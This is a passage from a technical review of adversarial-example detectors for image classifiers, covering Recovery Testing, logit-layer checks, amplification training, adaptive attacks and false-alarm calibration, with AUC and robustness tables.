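Recovery Testing, from *A Few Large Shifts*, makes predictions in the opposite direction. For each of K hidden layers, a small network Rₖ learns from clean images to rebuild the layer's activations zₖ from the final representation z_L. The error at layer k is

eₖ(x) = ‖zₖ(x) − Rₖ(z_L(x))‖²,

and the score is

RT(x) = (log K − H) · log(average of the K errors).

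To compute H, the detector uses the softmax function to convert the errors into positive shares that add up to 1, then takes the entropy of those shares. The entropy is log K if all the errors are equal and close to zero if one is much larger than the rest. The first factor therefore measures how concentrated the errors are, and the second measures their size. For example, four errors of 3 give a score of 0. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have the same average but give a score of about 1.5.

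The concentration factor is based on the hypothesis that attacks cause a few large shifts, but it contributes little to detection. Removing it lowered the average AUC over five attacks by 1.0 point, compared with 10.0 points for removing the size factor. The detector's success is therefore only weak evidence for the hypothesis, and the main evidence comes from the paired measurements.

An attack moves both the real activations zₖ and the version that Rₖ rebuilds. Yun and colleagues prove that the error rises if the real activations move further than the rebuilt ones by more than twice the largest error on clean inputs. The same argument works if the rebuilt activations move further, as one might expect when a perturbation grows mainly in the late layers. An attack can still keep the error low by moving both in the same direction by similar amounts.

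### Checking the class scores

Recovery Testing can't cover the class scores because no later layer exists from which to rebuild them. Logit-layer Testing covers them by making small changes to the input and observing how the answer responds. It uses up to six image transformations, which start out leaving the image unchanged. Training on clean images then adjusts them to alter the inner activations while keeping the predicted probabilities stable. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

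LT(x) = the average over transformations of [ log(H(x) · Δp) − log(Δz) ].

Here H(x) is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. Δz is the average squared change in the inner activations. Δp is the squared distance between the transformed image's probabilities and a vector with 1 for the originally predicted class and 0 for the others.

For example, if a two-class model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 after the transformation, Δp is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the probability drops to 0.4, Δp is 0.72. With the other quantities unchanged, the score rises by log 36, or about 3.6.

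The combined score first converts each of the two scores to its rank among clean images and then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution:

RLT(x) = RT_norm(x)² + LT_norm(x)².

An input that ranks above 97.7% of clean images on one score and 93.3% on the other gets a total of 2² + 1.5² = 6.25, while clean images average about 2. Squaring means the detector also flags unusually low scores.

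The table lists AUCs for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 121-layer DenseNet on ImageNet. BEYOND is an earlier detector that relies on a large external encoder.

| Data and attack | Recovery | Logit-layer | Combined | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-step (FGSM) | 99.93% | 97.50% | 99.85% | 98.89% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.99% | 99.60% | 99.99% | 99.16% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 85.38% | 97.47% | 95.95% | 99.27% |
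| ImageNet, one-step (FGSM) | 94.31% | 96.18% | 97.60% | 97.59% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 99.99% | 97.89% | 99.99% | 96.26% |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 92.18% | 94.06% | 91.19% | 95.46% |

The combination protects against the worst failures of Recovery Testing, but on ImageNet it did worse than either part against the Carlini–Wagner attack. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector adds about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier has, compared with 11.9 times for BEYOND.

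The 99.99% AUC for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 conflicts with another experiment in the same paper. With the same classifier and attack budget, the detector caught 88.86% of AutoAttack images at a 5% false-alarm rate and 93.87% at a 50% false-alarm rate. Those detection rates limit the AUC to about 96%, so the higher figure must come from a different version of the detector or different images.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks when false alarms have to be rare. In the 5% test, lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduced detection of one-step attacks from about 87% to 58%. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a CLIP classifier on ImageNet. A simple detector that scores residuals in CLIP's features caught only 18.3% of PGD attacks. Their detector, trained on PGD-attacked images, caught 99.97% with 27 false alarms among 100,000 clean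 images. None of these attacks was designed to evade a detector.

### Training a network to amplify

The detectors above use whatever growth a network already shows. In *Detecting Adversarial Data via Provable Adversarial Noise Amplification*, Mumcu and Yilmaz train a network to amplify adversarial changes more, using their special architecture and spectral loss. Spectral losses usually act on the layers' singular values. A small detector then checks for the larger growth when the network is in use. Mumcu and Yilmaz report that the method works against recent attacks and an adaptive attack designed to defeat it.

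Amplification may help the attacker as well. Suppose the head outputs yes when a number in the representation is above zero, and that number's clean value is 1. With a gain of 4, a perturbation of 0.25 can bring it to zero. Raising the gain to 8 without changing the clean value halves the perturbation needed. If the clean value also doubles, the attack is no easier, but the relative change stays the same, so detection may not improve.

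The network could instead amplify the perturbation in a part of the representation that the head does not use, which would give the detector a clear signal without affecting the answer. But an attacker who knows the design can look for a perturbation that changes the answer without changing that part. The defence works only if training ensures that every harmful perturbation also triggers the signal.

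Other experiments suggest that the danger is real. With the small network from *Amplification trojan network* in place, even tiny perturbations fool the classifier, though it still recognises clean images. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, built a module that can amplify or attenuate a perturbation's effect, depending on the sign of one operation. Training uses the amplified version as an example of what to avoid. Learning to make predictions worse in amplification mode made the classifier more robust in attenuation mode.

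Separate networks could reduce the conflict, with a robust one giving the answer and an amplifying one used only for detection. However, a perturbation built for the robust network might grow less in the amplifying one. For a single network, the most useful check would be to measure its robust accuracy without the detector, before and after amplification training. If that accuracy falls, the detector has to catch enough extra attacks to make up for the loss.

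### When the attacker knows the detector

Detectors that read a model's inner layers have a poor record against attackers who know about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner completely defeated a detector that read a ResNet's convolutional layers. Their attacked images fooled both the classifier and the detector, yet looked the same as the originals.

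To test a classifier and detector together, Yun and colleagues start with images that the classifier gets right before the attack and measure

system robust accuracy = 1 − the share of attacked images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

A detected attack counts as a success for the defence, even though the user gets no answer. If an attack fools the classifier on 90 of 100 images and the detector flags 60 of those 90, system robust accuracy is 70%. A detector that rejected every input would score 100%, so the figure means little without the false-alarm rate.

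The main adaptive attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, optimised for both misclassification and a low combined score. It used BPDA for the detector steps that would otherwise block gradients. The table gives the range over three levels of emphasis on evasion. For comparison, the second column shows what random flagging would achieve if the classifier were always wrong.

| False-alarm rate | Random flagging | Detector with ordinary classifier | Detector with adversarially trained classifier |
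|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20.72–23.39% | 93.32–93.57% |
| 25% | 25% | 44.48–54.32% | 93.97–95.40% |
| 50% | 50% | 68.53–74.83% | 96.32–97.30% |

With the ordinary classifier and a 5% false-alarm rate, the system withstood 99.27% of PGD attacks that ignored the detector, but less than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. Even the lower figure may be too high, because accuracy was lowest when the attack gave evasion the most weight, and higher weights weren't tested.

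The attacker faces a trade-off. On 1,000 images that PGD had already pushed into the wrong class, the direction that increased the classification loss almost always opposed the one that lowered the Recovery Testing score, with a median cosine of −0.76 between them. Still, the table shows that attacks can often balance the two goals. Logit-layer Testing was easier to evade. When the attack targeted it alone, system accuracy was 46.5% at a 50% false-alarm rate, which is worse than flagging inputs at random.

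The results with an adversarially trained classifier look much better, but the detector may contribute little to them. If the attack fooled this classifier on only 7% of images and the detector flagged inputs at random, system accuracy would be 93.4%, 94.8% and 96.5% at the three false-alarm rates, very close to the measured values. Alternatively, the attack might have fooled the classifier often, and the detector might have caught most of those cases. Telling these explanations apart requires the classifier's own accuracy under the same attack.

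If the attack did fool the classifier on only 7% of images, it was probably weak. Under AutoAttack, the model with the highest score mentioned earlier (75.28%) still classifies correctly only about 80% of the images it gets right without an attack. An attack can become less effective against the classifier if it gives too much weight to evading detection.

In another experiment, which shows more clearly what the detector adds, Yun and colleagues paired it with three adversarially trained classifiers. The classifiers had robust accuracies of 6.84%, 12.71% and 55.88% under an adaptive attack, and the detector raised these to 77.44%, 74.57% and 83.08%. It therefore caught about 62% of the attacks that had fooled the most robust classifier. This is a substantial gain, but 83.08% is still ten points below the 93% in the other test. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) notes that tailored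 attacks have fooled detectors paired with adversarially trained classifiers in several studies.

A gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries left the defended system with 97.62% accuracy at a 5% false-alarm rate. But the attack queried only the classifier's output and did not optimize against the detector's score, so the result provides little evidence about whether an attacker could evade the detector.

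An adaptive attack on layer regression lowered the AUC to between 78% and 81%. Mumcu and Yilmaz had added a defence that randomly reorders the pieces from the three layers before the small network receives them. Three pieces have only six possible orders, so a thorough test should average over all of them. The results also barely changed as the budget rose from 4 to 128 levels. A larger budget should make evasion much easier, so the attack was probably not finding the best perturbations.

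Training a detector against informed attackers helps only partly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, on attacks that target both. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. On CIFAR-10, with about 5.5% false alarms, 57% of successful PGD attacks got past the verifier. An L2 attack not used in training got past it 96% of the time.

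### False alarms and recalibration

To set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, Yun and colleagues sort the scores of n clean images from lowest to highest and use the score at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 100 images, this is the 96th score. A new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 5/101, or just under 5%.

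This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate from any one set can be higher than the guaranteed rate. The false-alarm rate on other images had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points with 100 calibration images and 0.25 percentage points with 2,500.

The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images. Yun and colleagues altered clean CIFAR-10 images, and the table shows the results with the old threshold and with one recalculated on images altered in the same way.

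| Change to the images | False alarms, old threshold | False alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The detector therefore reacts to unusual images in general, including harmless ones. Random noise of up to 8/255 that didn't change the classifier's answer left the false-alarm rate at 4.46%, while noise of up to 32/255 raised it to 17.51%.

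Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, which can make a detector miss more attacks. Wan and Yang measured this effect when they moved detectors from ImageNet to other image collections, with a target of 0.5% false alarms. On photographs of food, recalibrating the residual detector cut false alarms from 3.15% to 0.15% but also cut detection from 47.76% to 9.45%. On textures, detection fell from 57% to 1%. Their own detector detected every attack on both collections before and after recalibration, though the attacks in each test came from only 256 source images.

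Accounting for the kind of harmless variation to expect may work better than raising the detection threshold. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies systems in which one device runs the early layers of a network and sends their output to another device. Noise on the connection can make clean features look much like attacked ones. A detector that accounted for the properties of this noise consistently did better than one that ignored it. Both were worse at detecting attacks when the network was split at a later layer.

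The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of inputs is under attack, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · system clean accuracy + p · system robust accuracy,

where system clean accuracy counts a clean image as correct only if the classifier gets it right and the detector lets it through. Against one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, a 1% false-alarm rate gave 91.77% clean and 71.43% robust accuracy, while a 10% rate gave 84.60% and 97.26%. If 1% of inputs are under attack, the lower false-alarm rate is better, with 91.57% overall accuracy against 84.73%. If half are, the higher rate is better, with 90.93% against 81.60%. These figures assume attackers who ignore the detector, so a system that expects adaptive attacks needs robust accuracies measured against them.
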